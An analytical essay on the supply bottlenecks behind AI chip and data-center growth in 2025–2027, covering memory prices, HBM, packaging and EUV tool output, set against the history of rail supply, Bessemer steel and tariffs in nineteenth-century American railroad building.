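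Local opposition has seriously delayed some large projects that had money and customers. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico to get its first power in 2029, after the state refused to let a gas pipeline cross its land. By September, SemiAnalysis expected the first gas in spring 2027. In October, Oracle issued a force majeure notice after state regulators blocked the pipeline, according to The Week. Such a notice is a legal step that protects a company when events outside its control delay a project. Google also stopped work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, and permit delays in Michigan put a Microsoft project in doubt.

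Inexperienced developers may cause more delays than protesters do. Bloomberg's Chris Bryant says first-time developers are building almost half of the planned American capacity. Established companies know to order transformers years ahead and to allow time for testing, but many of these newcomers are only now learning how long delivery takes.

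## How fast chip and memory factories can expand

Memory is the best test of how firm the limit on chip production is, because prices rose so much between 2025 and 2026 that manufacturers had every reason to make more. Revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and AI chips, grew 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and reached nearly $200 billion, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, while shipments grew only about 4 percent.

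4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5

The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Supply grew 4 percent while the price rose 350 percent, which is a supply elasticity of about 0.01. Some of the price rise comes from a shift toward expensive high-bandwidth memory, but even if prices for the same products rose half as much, the elasticity would be little more than 0.02.

### Why there were no spare memory factories

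Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Demand from AI then rose. A model stores data on every piece of text it has read or written in the current task, called the KV cache, and it needs a much larger cache to reason at length or work through long documents. Patel says this was clear in 2024 but took about a year to show up in memory prices. Manufacturers waited another three to six months before they started building factories, which takes two years. He therefore expected no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028.

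Micron told investors in December 2025 that it expected the memory shortage to last beyond 2026 and that it could supply several important customers with only half to two-thirds of what they wanted. It also bought an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, which is quicker than building one.

Han (2026), in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*, reported that by June 2026 the shortage had spread from high-bandwidth memory to nearly every kind of memory. Large customers signed long-term contracts, which left less for everyone else. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027 as more large customers signed such contracts. In October, industry sources predicted that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two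 or three quarters, according to Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts rather than total production, since the makers are adding machines.

Price increases have begun to slow. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm forecasts increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two. Together, these would raise prices by 8 to 31 percent over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027. Neither firm predicts a fall that year, which is consistent with Patel's date for the new factories.

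### What the shortage did to phones and computers

Several predictions Patel made in March can now be checked. He said memory had tripled in price, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, and would double again. An iPhone with 12 gigabytes would cost Apple about $100 more to make, or $150 including the increase in storage costs. Makers of cheap phones would suffer more because memory is a larger share of their costs and they earn less on each phone. SemiAnalysis projected that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

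He was right about the direction. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported from TrendForce's research that phone makers kept cutting production in the autumn as they used up memory bought at lower prices. But a fall to 800 million would be a 27 percent drop in one year, and shrinking production alone doesn't confirm a drop that large. Prices also seem to have risen less than he expected. If his threefold increase and Counterpoint's 4.5-fold increase start from about the same level, memory prices rose by half between March and the third quarter.

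Patel also expected DRAM prices to rise faster than prices for flash memory, which stores files. Phones and computers use a larger share of the world's flash than of its DRAM, so weak sales of those devices should free up more flash. But TrendForce forecast that flash prices would rise faster in the fourth quarter, by 15 to 20 percent, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). This is weak evidence against Patel because it covers only one quarter and DRAM prices had already risen so much.

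Some of the demand for memory is stockpiling. Computer makers were still buying it eagerly in the fourth quarter, although higher costs were hurting laptop sales, because they feared that supply would be even tighter in 2027 as memory manufacturers moved capacity to server memory.

Memory also takes a growing share of AI spending. Patel put it at about a third of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026. By August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and flash together at 47 percent for the big cloud companies, rising to 68 percent in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. TrendForce expected total spending to grow by half that year, so for every $100 spent in 2026, the companies would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48, even though they plan to add far more processors, buildings and power equipment.

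### Why high-bandwidth memory uses so much silicon

An ordinary memory chip is mostly a dense grid of cells, each storing one bit. The chips in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have less room for cells. Manufacturers stack about a dozen chips and connect them with thousands of tiny metal wires that run down through the silicon, and no cells fit where the wires pass. Each chip also needs space for extra circuits to move so many bits at once.

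Stacking memory chips also wastes more of them, because manufacturers have to thin each chip first and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers had an independent 98 percent chance of surviving (an invented figure) and any failure ruined the stack, about 78 percent of stacks would work.

0.98¹² = 0.78

More than a fifth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks fail, and the good chips in them are lost too. Because of these losses, HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory.

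Ordinary memory would give AI companies more bits from each wafer, but the processor could not reach them fast enough. Data enters and leaves a processor along its edges, which have room for a limited number of connections. A stack of the HBM in Nvidia's Rubin takes up about 13 millimeters of that edge and has 2,048 data lines, each carrying 10 billion bits a second. Ordinary memory has 64 lines in the same space, or 128 by a generous count, each carrying up to 8 billion bits a second.

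| Memory along 13 millimeters of edge | Calculation | Data per second |
|---|---|---|
| One HBM stack | 2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 | 2,560 gigabytes |
| Ordinary memory, 128 lines | 128 × 8 billion ÷ 8 | 128 gigabytes |
| Ordinary memory, 64 lines | 64 × 8 billion ÷ 8 | 64 gigabytes |

HBM is 20 to 40 times as fast as ordinary memory. Suppose a processor has room for eight stacks of HBM and must read 200 gigabytes of a model's data for each step of its answer. With HBM, it reads about 20 terabytes a second, enough for about 100 steps a second. With ordinary memory, it could take only about five. When the processor serves many users at once, it can read the model's data once for all of them at each step, but it must also read a separate KV cache for each user.

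Patel's interviewer suggested that AI agents working unattended for hours might not need such speed. Patel replied that customers with the most valuable work don't want to wait a day for something that could take hours. But he estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth by running it about half as fast on the chips it already had. If that is right, companies could get several times as much output from existing hardware whenever customers accept slower answers. They have little reason to do so while enough people pay for speed, but a longer shortage could give them a reason to run routine or overnight work more slowly.

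If the world made 300 million fewer phones, as SemiAnalysis projected for 2026, the wafers saved could make enough HBM for only about 5 GW of Rubin chips, and somewhat less in practice because AI servers also use ordinary memory. At 6 gigabytes per phone, the cut would free 1.8 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the same wafers would make about 510 million gigabytes of HBM. A gigawatt powers about 350,000 Rubin chips with 288 gigabytes each, or about 100 million gigabytes.

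### How the packaging shortage eased

The packaging shortage of 2023 eased because TSMC expanded its CoWoS lines almost fivefold in two years, to about 70,000 wafers a month. CoWoS places processors and memory side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that contains the wires between them. The wires are much coarser than the patterns on the chips, so TSMC can print them with older machines instead of EUV tools.

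A rough calculation suggests packaging is no longer far behind the rest of the chain. If each packaging wafer holds a dozen Rubin units, a gigawatt needs about 29,000 wafers.

70,000 × 12 months ÷ 29,000 = 29 GW a year

That matches the 29 GW of new data centers that the SemiAnalysis forecast implies worldwide in 2026. In industry forecasts from the end of 2025, TSMC passes 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, enough for about 41 GW a year. But packaging could become the limit again if wafers arrive faster than expected, or if chip designers put more silicon into each unit, as Nvidia plans to do with the next version of Rubin.

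### What ASML can add

ASML's output is less fixed than Patel assumed. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects it to ship over 50 percent more standard EUV tools in 2026 than in 2025. The two 30 percent increases that ASML described in July would come after that. Customers have ordered nearly everything it can make through 2027, according to a July 2026 news story carried by Euronext.

Even rapid growth in ASML's output would take years to have much effect on the total number of tools. If ASML kept increasing its output by 30 percent a year through 2030, it would make about 145 tools in 2029 and 185 in 2030. The world would then have about 860, compared with 750 if output stayed at its 2028 level. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the ceiling on yearly chip production would be about 245 GW instead of 215 GW. Tools shipped in 2030 would add little to production that year, because it takes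 many months for ASML to build and test each one in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer and test it again.

Mirror production is one of the hardest steps to speed up. Zeiss coats each mirror with dozens of alternating layers, each a few nanometers thick, that reflect EUV light. A small error in a layer or in the mirror's curve spoils the image. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per tool, so the 65 tools planned for 2026 need about 1,200 mirrors, and 110 tools a year would need almost 2,000. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss, all highly specialized, work on the mirrors. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes the light source, also has a long chain of suppliers.

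In March, Patel said that neither ASML nor Zeiss had tried to expand on anything like the scale AI would need. But ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The campus can hardly add much capacity before 2028, and ASML still needs the mirrors and light sources for it.

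### Faster tools

Making existing tools faster helps sooner than building new ones, because an upgrade can apply to every tool already in use. The world will have about 340 EUV tools at the end of 2026. If upgrades made all of them 20 percent faster, the gain would equal 68 new tools, more than ASML makes that year.

ASML (2026) says many of its upgrades are mostly software, so factories can install them without stopping the machines for long. Customers are buying as many as they can. Evertiq reports that revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, above ASML's forecast.

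Brighter light can also speed up the tools. Patel expects the light source to go from 500 to 1,000 watts, but that would not double the output, because brighter light shortens only the exposure. A tool that processes 75 wafers an hour spends 48 seconds on each. Suppose 30 of those seconds go to exposure and 18 to moving and aligning the wafer (an invented split). Doubling the light would cut the exposure to 15 seconds and the total to 33, raising output to 109 wafers an hour, a gain of 45 percent.

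High-NA tools, ASML's newest EUV machines, use wider optics to print finer patterns, so one pass can sometimes replace two or three. They are in addition to the 65 standard tools. Intel began using them in production in 2026, but other chipmakers are still deciding when to adopt them. They expose only half as much area at a time as standard tools, which makes them harder to use for large AI processors.

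Some of these gains will go to making more complicated chips. ASML says the latest memory processes need more lithography per wafer, with both EUV and older tools. That raises the number of passes per gigawatt, which Patel's calculation holds fixed.

### Older factories and hotter chips

Factories that make 7-nanometer chips, the generation of Nvidia's 2020 A100, could in principle make AI chips without EUV tools. They can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns, and expose the finest layers several times. Patel's interviewer argued that chips made this way would lose surprisingly little performance. At the same numerical precision, a Blackwell chip does only about three times as many operations as an A100, and part of that gain comes from better design.

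Patel considers this comparison misleading because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. A smaller chip has to send more of its data over the slower links. He says Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as productive as the older Hopper chips when running certain models at a speed users like, though they are rated for only two or three times as many operations.

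That example also supports his interviewer's position. As Patel points out, Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of factory process, so the twentyfold gain must come from design, networking and software. Nvidia could use some of these improvements in a new 7-nanometer chip, although Patel thinks others need the newer process. He accepts that companies may eventually turn to older factories if computing becomes valuable enough.

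A more basic problem for the older factories in 2026 and 2027 is that their 7-nanometer AI chips still need high-bandwidth memory. If memory is the tightest input, making more processors does not increase total AI computing capacity. The chips also use more electricity than newer ones for the same work.

Running chips at higher power gives similarly small returns. A processor needs a higher voltage to run faster, and its power use grows roughly with the speed times the square of the voltage. If voltage rises in step with speed, power grows with the cube of speed, so doubling the power makes the chip only 26 percent faster. This is close to Patel's estimate of 20 percent. A chip that is waiting for memory gains even less.

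### Three-dimensional memory

Memory makers hope to get more bits from each wafer by changing the shape of the cells. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature they can print. Present cells occupy 6F², and the next design would occupy 4F², which would fit 50 percent more cells in the same area. The gain for a whole chip would be smaller because the circuits around the cells don't shrink as much.

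3D DRAM would come after that. It stacks many layers of cells within a single chip, whereas HBM stacks layers that are each printed as a separate chip. In 3D DRAM, one EUV pass would help form cells in many layers at once, so each pass could produce far more bits. Patel thinks this is very likely to work and expects it at the end of the decade or early in the next.

To make three-dimensional memory, factories would need many more deposition and etching machines, and refitting would interrupt production for a while. The technology will therefore come too late to ease the present shortage. It matters mainly for the 2030s, when it could greatly reduce the 0.9 million EUV passes that memory needs per gigawatt.

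### China and the Terafab

China makes chips at 7 and 14 nanometers with DUV tools bought from ASML. Patel expects China to be able to build such tools entirely domestically by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year, though he calls that number a wild guess. ASML expects to ship about 130 of its most advanced DUV tools in 2026. Without large numbers of its own EUV machines, China will mainly add less efficient AI chips to the world's supply, and most of those will probably go to Chinese data centers. Patel thinks China could overtake the rest of the world's chip industry if AI develops slowly enough to give it another decade.

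Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas is a more direct attempt to get around the shortage. Musk has talked of a factory that processes a million wafers a month, which no company does at a single site. Making that many 3-nanometer wafers would take 240 million EUV passes a year.

240 million ÷ 590,000 passes per tool = about 407 tools

That is more than the world's stock at the end of 2026. Patel thinks Musk could build a cleanroom in a year or two but would need much longer to learn to make advanced chips in it. ASML takes the project seriously enough to include it in its capacity plans. But near full size, the project would need tools that would otherwise go to TSMC and the memory makers, so it would do little to raise world output before ASML expands.

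### New factories and their dates

The table gives the dates that chipmakers had announced by early 2026.

| Company | Factory | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X in Cheongju, South Korea | Early 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First factory at Yongin, South Korea | Cleanroom opens February 2027 |
| Micron | First new factory in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Factory bought in Taiwan | Second half of 2027 |
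| TSMC | Second factory in Arizona, 3-nanometer | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung | P5 in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| Micron | Second new factory in Idaho | End of 2028 |
| Micron | New York | 2030 |

Some of these dates may now be earlier. In July, ASML said all its memory customers were speeding up their plans, and it expected its revenue from memory makers to grow 75 percent in 2026, compared with 25 percent from makers of advanced processors. This suggests that memory makers found room for new machines sooner than Patel thought possible, perhaps by fitting them into existing buildings. The 4 percent growth in shipments shows that little of that investment had reached customers by the third quarter. A factory needs months to install and adjust a tool, and each wafer then takes months to process.

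Among processor makers, TSMC planned to invest $52 to $56 billion in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Patel's interviewer put 3-nanometer production at a round 150,000 wafers a month and assumed that 2-nanometer production would eventually match it. At Patel's estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the two processes together could supply about 65 GW a year. The SemiAnalysis forecast implies 58 GW of new data centers worldwide in 2028, which would take nearly nine-tenths of that output and leave very little for phones. If Patel's estimate is double the true figure, as the chip area suggests it could be, AI would need less than half of the output.

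Memory looks tighter. At Patel's 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, 29 GW takes 4.9 million memory wafers in 2026, and 58 GW takes 9.9 million in 2028. The world's DRAM factories process roughly 24 million a year, so AI's share would rise from about 20 percent to 40 percent if nobody added capacity. Meeting the increase without taking memory from other products would require another 410,000 wafers a month, or about four large factories processing 100,000 each. Enough are due to open by 2028, but a new factory takes a year or more to reach full output, so phone and computer makers will probably have to give up more memory until at least 2028.

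## How nineteenth-century railroads got their rails

American railroads once needed rails as urgently as AI companies now need chips. They built 2,249 miles of new line in 1867 and 11,569 in 1882. For much of that time the United States made less iron than Britain and was only beginning to make steel in large amounts, so the railroads bought many of their rails abroad.

### What a mile of track needed

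Builders first had to make a fairly level bed, mostly with shovels, carts and horses. Suppose a hypothetical mile of line runs along an earth bank 5 feet high and 14 feet wide at the top, with sloping sides. The bank contains about 21,000 cubic yards of earth, so 100 men each moving 10 cubic yards a day would need three weeks to build it. The work was far lighter on level prairie and far heavier in mountains.

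Crews next laid wooden ties to hold the rails in place. At one every two feet, a mile of track needed 2,640 ties. The crews then set the rails on top, spiked them to the ties and joined them end to end. Clark (1929), in *History of Manufactures in the United States*, writes that many rails in the early 1860s were only 21 feet long, because most mills couldn't roll longer ones in one heating. A mile of track needed about 500 rails of that length.

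Engineers described a rail by its weight per yard. With rails of 60 pounds a yard, the weight for a mile in gross tons of 2,240 pounds is:

60 pounds × 1,760 yards × 2 rails ÷ 2,240 = 94.3 tons

At about 94 tons of rail a mile, ten thousand miles of new line needed about 940,000 tons. The usual rail of the late 1860s was slightly lighter, at 56 pounds a yard, or 88 tons a mile.

Railroads needed rails for new lines, sidings and second tracks, and to replace worn ones. They used 1.99 million tons in 1881, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research series *Rail Consumption for United States*. The 9,846 miles of new line they opened that year needed about 930,000 tons at 60 pounds a yard, less than half the total.

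Steel rails for one mile of track cost about $12,500 at the mill in 1869 and $2,700 in 1885. Foreign investors supplied some of the money, and Clark says that much of this capital reached America as Bessemer steel rails.

### Iron rails and the puddlers

Until the late 1860s nearly all American rails were wrought iron, which was made in two steps. A blast furnace turned ore into pig iron, which is too brittle for rails because it contains a lot of carbon. Workers called puddlers then removed the carbon.

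*Iron and Steel in Nineteenth-Century America* (Temin, 1964) explains how puddling worked. A low wall kept the burning fuel from touching the iron but let the flames pass over it. The puddler stirred the molten iron through an opening in the furnace. As the carbon burned away, the iron's melting point rose above the temperature of the furnace, and the metal turned into a stiff paste. The puddler gathered the paste into balls, and a machine squeezed out much of the slag, the glassy waste mixed into the iron. Grooved rollers then pressed the hot iron into bars. Mills stacked such bars, reheated them until they welded together and rolled the stack into rails.

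Bishop writes in *The Beginnings of Cheap Steel* that a puddling furnace could handle only 400 to 500 pounds of iron at a time, in balls of 70 or 80 pounds. The men could not have lifted and turned anything heavier. Henry Bessemer, the English inventor whose process later replaced puddling in rail mills, put a furnace's output at 500 pounds in two hours. At that rate, one furnace needed about 845 hours to make the iron for a mile of track with 60-pound rails.

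211,200 pounds ÷ 500 × 2 hours = 845 hours

American mills made 808,866 tons of iron rails in 1872. Puddling that much iron would have taken about 1,200 furnaces running 20 hours a day, 300 days a year. The mills needed fewer because they also rolled worn-out rails into new ones, as a mill in Chicago had done since 1858.

A company that wanted more wrought iron had to build more furnaces and find more puddlers. The work was hot and exhausting, and a puddler had to judge from the look and feel of the metal when it was ready. Taussig (1915), in *Some Aspects of the Tariff Question*, thinks Britain stayed ahead partly because it already had the skilled and powerful men this work required.

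### How long a rail lasted

Iron rails often failed before they wore thin. They were made of layers with bits of slag between them, and heavy wheels could split the layers apart, especially at the joints. A rail might need replacing within a year or two on the busiest stretches, but could last much longer on quiet lines.

The average time between rail replacements can be estimated from the rails that did not go into new lines. From 1874 to 1878, there were enough of these each year to re-lay 7.5 percent of the existing network, assuming rails weighed 60 pounds a yard. If all of them had been replacements, an average mile would have received new rails every 13 years. The true interval was longer because some of the rails went into sidings and second tracks.

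From 1883 to 1885, when steel had largely replaced iron in new rails, the leftover rails were enough to re-lay only 5.7 percent of the network a year. This is only weak evidence that steel lasted longer, because much of the network was still too new to need replacing.

Steel was better suited to heavy traffic because it solidified from a liquid and had no layers to split. Some of the first American steel rails, laid near Chicago in 1865, were still in use ten years later, though nobody recorded how many trains had passed over them.

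Steel rails could be worth a much higher price than iron because they lasted longer. As an invented example, suppose iron rails cost $75 a ton and last two years on a busy line, while steel rails cost $150 a ton and last ten. Over ten years, the railroad spends $375 a ton on iron or $150 on steel, before interest and the scrap value of the old rails. With steel, it also sends out a crew to replace the rails four fewer times. On a quiet line where iron lasts ten years, steel wouldn't be worth the extra price unless it lasted more than twenty.

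Steel also let railroads run heavier trains. Taussig says they could make engines and cars two to four times as large.

### Making steel with air

Before the Bessemer process, steelmakers removed the carbon from pig iron by puddling, then put some back by heating the wrought iron with charcoal. This steel was good enough for knives and tools but much too expensive for rails.

In August 1856 Bessemer announced that he could remove the carbon from molten pig iron by blowing cold air through it. The oxygen in the air burned the carbon and silicon in the iron, which released enough heat to keep the metal liquid without any other fuel. Bessemer claimed to treat 800 pounds in 30 minutes, more than six times the rate of a puddling furnace. Later converters, as the vessels were called, treated several tons in about 20 minutes.

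His first customers ran into two problems. One was that it was hard to stop the air at the right moment to leave the carbon steel needs, which is between 0.15 and 1.70 percent depending on its use. The metallurgist Robert Mushet solved this by burning off all the carbon and then adding a measured amount of manganese-rich pig iron. The pig iron put back the right amount of carbon, and its manganese removed oxygen that the blast had left in the metal.

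The other problem was phosphorus, which makes steel brittle. Puddling removed much of it, but Bessemer's process left it in. In 1866 the owners of the American patents repeated Bessemer's warning that suitable iron could contain no more than 0.075 percent phosphorus, less than two pounds in a ton. Chemistry was so undeveloped that the only way to find out whether an iron would work was to try it. The patent owners offered to test iron for $75 a ton.

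Most ores in the eastern United States contained too much phosphorus for Bessemer steel. Steelmakers turned to mines around Lake Superior and shipped the ore hundreds of miles by rail and water to be smelted with Pennsylvania coal. Swank (1902), in *Iron and Steel, Iron Ore, and Coal Statistics for the United States*, reports that shipments from the region grew from 473,567 tons in 1867 to 9 million in 1890, though not all of this ore was pure enough for Bessemer steel. In 1879 two English inventors, Thomas and Gilchrist, found that a converter with a different lining could remove phosphorus. By then, American rail mills had already built their business around the purer ores.

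### From six test rails to a hundred thousand tons

Bessemer's discovery took about a decade to become an American industry. The ironmaster Abram Hewitt built an experimental converter in Trenton soon after the 1856 announcement, but he gave up when he heard about the early failures. The patents were also in dispute. William Kelly, a Kentucky ironmaker, had convinced the US patent office that he had thought of the air blast first. Bessemer held the American patents for the machinery and Mushet the one for manganese, so a steelmaker needed rights from all three.

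A mill in Chicago rolled six steel rails as a test in May 1865. The owners of the rival patents combined them in 1866. In August 1867, the Cambria Iron Company rolled the first American steel rails made to a regular commercial order at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, using steel from a plant near Harrisburg, according to Swank (1892) and Sellew (1915), excerpted in *First U.S. Bessemer Steel Rails*. American mills made slightly more than 2,000 tons of steel rails that year, enough for about 22 miles.

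The patent owners advertised for customers. A licence cost $5,000, plus a royalty of about $5 a ton on steel for rails, which was less than 4 percent of the price of rails in 1869. In return, the buyer received plans for a plant and could send workers to train at an existing one in Troy, New York. The owners could inspect the buyer's accounts, and the buyer had to keep the technical information from anyone without a licence.

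Their best plant cost $200,000 and made 50 tons of steel a day, about enough for half a mile of track. The engineer Alexander Holley did the most to improve on this. The bottom of a converter wore out after one to three uses, and a worker had to wait for the converter to cool before climbing in to repair it. Holley designed a bottom that a crew could replace while the rest of the converter was still hot. He also rearranged the converters so workers could move the metal away more easily.

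By 1880 eleven plants were operating, and each could make more than 100,000 tons a year. A plant of the original design, working 300 days a year, would have made 15,000 tons. Larger equipment and many smaller improvements also helped raise output.

Starting a steelworks was still risky. The Freedom Iron and Steel Works in Lewistown, Pennsylvania, made its first steel in May 1868 and failed the next year. Its iron contained too much phosphorus, the plant used the older British layout, and the company was probably short of money. Temin says any one of these problems could have ruined it. The equipment ended up at a steelworks in Joliet, Illinois.

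### Where the rails came from

British mills filled much of the gap while American steelmakers were learning to make steel. British rail exports to the United States rose from 63,000 tons in 1865 to 472,000 in 1870, when American railroads used 910,000 tons of rails. Britain produced almost 6 million tons of pig iron that year, compared with 1.7 million in the United States. Making all the railroads' rails in America from fresh iron would have taken roughly three-quarters of the country's pig iron, including the metal lost in puddling. Re-rolling old rails would have reduced this share, but makers of stoves, machinery and other iron goods would still have had to compete for the rest.

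The table shows new line, American output of Bessemer steel rails, and net imports of iron and steel rails combined. Net imports are the amount of rail the railroads used minus the American output listed in the Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Abstract of the United States*. A dash means these records have no figure.

| Year | New line, miles | Steel rails made, thousand tons | Net rail imports, thousand tons | Duty on steel rails, per ton | Price of steel rails, per ton |
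|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 2,249 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 1869 | 4,615 | 9 | – | 45% of value | $132.25 |
| 1871 | 7,379 | 34 | 505 | $28.00 | $102.50 |
| 1872 | 5,870 | 84 | 473 | $28.00, then $25.20 | $112.00 |
| 1873 | 4,097 | 115 | 230 | $25.20 | $120.50 |
| 1875 | 1,711 | 260 | 16 | $25.20, then $28.00 | $68.75 |
| 1877 | 2,274 | 386 | None | $28.00 | $45.50 |
| 1880 | 6,706 | 852 | 259 | $28.00 | $67.50 |
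| 1881 | 9,846 | 1,188 | 344 | $28.00 | $61.13 |
| 1882 | 11,569 | 1,284 | 197 | $28.00 | $48.50 |
| 1883 | 6,745 | 1,149 | 32 | $28.00, then $17.00 | $37.75 |
| 1885 | 2,975 | 959 | None | $17.00 | $28.50 |
| 1887 | 12,876 | 2,102 | 137 | $17.00 | $37.08 |
| 1890 | 5,427 | 1,868 | None | $17.00, then $13.44 | $31.75 |

The mileage figures come from NBER's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*, which leaves out sidings and second tracks. Its total through 1879 is within 2 percent of the Census Bureau's count. The figures for single years are less certain. Clark gives 7,745 miles for 1869, while the table gives 4,615. But his total for the four years from 1869 is nearly 25,000 miles, close to NBER's 23,942, so the two sources probably assign some of the same lines to different years.

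Prices before 1879 are in paper dollars, which were worth less than gold dollars. Part of the fall in rail prices during the 1870s therefore reflects the paper dollar's recovery rather than cheaper production.

Americans laid tens of thousands of miles of railroad with iron rails before cheap steel existed. They had about 30,600 miles by the end of 1860 and 39,000 by the end of 1867. From 1869 to 1872, American mills made only enough steel rails for about 1,700 miles, while the network grew to almost 66,000 miles. Some imported rails were steel, but the trade figures don't separate them from iron. American mills first made more steel rails than iron rails in 1877, when the country had nearly 79,000 miles of line.

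Imports supplied about 42 percent of the rails that American railroads used in 1871. Imports disappeared after the panic of 1873, then returned when building picked up. Between 1878 and 1881 the railroads' annual use of rails rose by 1.2 million tons. American steel supplied about 59 percent of the increase, imports 29 percent and American iron rails the remaining 12 percent. The old iron mills had evidently kept enough equipment and workers to raise their output by half in those three years, but output of iron rails then fell from 436,000 tons in 1881 to 13,000 in 1885.

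### The tariff

In 1871 Congress introduced a duty of $28 a ton on imported steel rails, which added about $2,600 to the cost of a mile of track. The duty was 27 percent of the American price that year, but by 1877 prices had fallen so far that it was 62 percent.

British rails cost between £10 and £18 a ton in the years before 1875, but by the early 1880s they sometimes sold for less than £4 10s, or about $22, according to the Scientific American Supplement. With the $28 duty, a ton at that price cost an American buyer about $50 before shipping. American mills charged an average of $37.75 a ton in 1883, and net imports fell to 32,000 tons.

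Without the duty, British mills could probably have undercut American mills, so the tariff made rails more expensive for railroads, at least in those years. But the tariff doesn't fully explain the American price. After Congress cut the duty to $17, a $22 British rail would have cost $39 plus shipping, while American mills were selling theirs for $28.50 in 1885. Competition among the American mills had pushed the price well below what the tariff allowed.

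It is harder to say whether the tariff helped American mills expand. The tariff guaranteed them higher prices while they were learning, but they also had excellent ore and coal, and the cost records are too poor to separate the effects. Temin complains that steelmakers answered their critics with "folk tales" about costs and profits.

### Patents and pools

The steelmakers also tried to limit competition among themselves. In 1877 the firms with licences formed the Bessemer Steel Company, also known as the Bessemer Association. Holley's confidential technical reports then went only to its members. For some time before 1885, newcomers could not get the rights to the Bessemer process. Some built open-hearth furnaces instead, which made steel more slowly but could be profitable on a smaller scale.

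These restrictions probably kept some firms out, but the existing plants still expanded quickly. Their output of steel rails rose every year from 1869 to 1882, including the depression years after 1873.

In 1887 the rail makers formed a pool, an agreement that gave each company a share of the market. Members of a pool have less reason to cut prices, because they can't keep the extra sales. From 1888 to 1892 the average price stayed between $29.25 and $31.75, although output varied between 1.3 and 1.9 million tons. These steady prices are consistent with a working pool, though steady costs could also explain them.

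Stronger evidence comes from 1897, when a later pool collapsed. The average price fell from $28.00 in 1896 to $18.75, while output rose by 47 percent. Mills could evidently have made many more rails than they were selling at the pool's price.

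## Whether iron and steel held back railroad building

Some writers see steel rails as an early version of today's chip bottleneck. The Heat Formula, a newsletter, says that the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie "owned the constraint" on railroad building in the 1870s, and compares rails with later bottlenecks, including semiconductors. American Heritage's *The Age Of Steel* (2025) makes the milder claim that cheap steel track fueled the boom that gave the United States the world's largest rail network by 1900.

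Carnegie is a poor example of a supplier controlling a bottleneck, because no single owner controlled the supply of Bessemer rails. Clark writes that seven American mills were already rolling them in 1873, while Carnegie's Edgar Thomson works was still under construction. The works began rolling rails in 1875, when railroads built only 1,711 miles of new line. By 1881 the country had eleven such mills, according to Holley's *On Rail Patterns*.

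A better case for a steel bottleneck is that rails became so expensive during booms that some railroads may have put off building. British mills may have been unable to ship enough to make up the shortfall. The great expansion of the 1880s may therefore not have been possible until steel became cheap.

### The signs of a shortage

If rails had been the binding constraint, railroads with plenty of money and workers would have finished their roadbeds and then waited for rails. Rail prices would have climbed while the mileage of new line stayed flat or fell, even as imports rose. If rising demand had driven prices up instead, railroads would have built more, used more rails and paid more for them at the same time. In a middle case, mills would have taken a year or two to respond to high prices, so some lines would have opened late.

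The table compares mileage with rail use and prices. Most of the figures for rails come from Kent's *Irregularity in Railroad Building, and Recent Business Depressions* (1884).

| Years | New line built per year | Rails used per year | Price of rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 to 1871 | +60% | +48% | –9% (iron) |
| 1871 to 1872 | –20% | +14% | +21% (iron) |
| 1877 to 1880 | +195% | +129% | +48% (steel) |
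| 1880 to 1882 | +73% | +9% | –28% (steel) |
| 1885 to 1887 | +333% | +133% | +30% (steel) |

1872 looks like the only year when a rail shortage could have reduced building. In the other periods, railroads built much more even when rails became more expensive. Kent thought railroad building drove the iron trade, and he blamed irregular building for the depressions that began in 1873 and the early 1880s.

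### The boom of 1868 to 1873

Rails did not hold back the first part of this boom. The price of iron rails fell from about $77 a ton in 1869 to $70 in 1871, although the price in gold probably rose a little because the paper dollar was gaining value. Rail imports grew by 81 percent in those two years.

In 1872 the price of iron rails jumped to $85 a ton and new mileage fell by a fifth, even though railroads received more rails than ever. Imports slipped by 6 percent, but American mills raised their output by 29 percent. If rails weighed 60 pounds a yard, the new lines of 1871 took about 700,000 of the 1.2 million tons that railroads used, leaving 500,000 tons for repairs, sidings and stock. In 1872 new lines took 550,000 tons, and the amount left for other uses rose to more than 800,000 tons. This increase would have been enough for 3,300 miles of new line.

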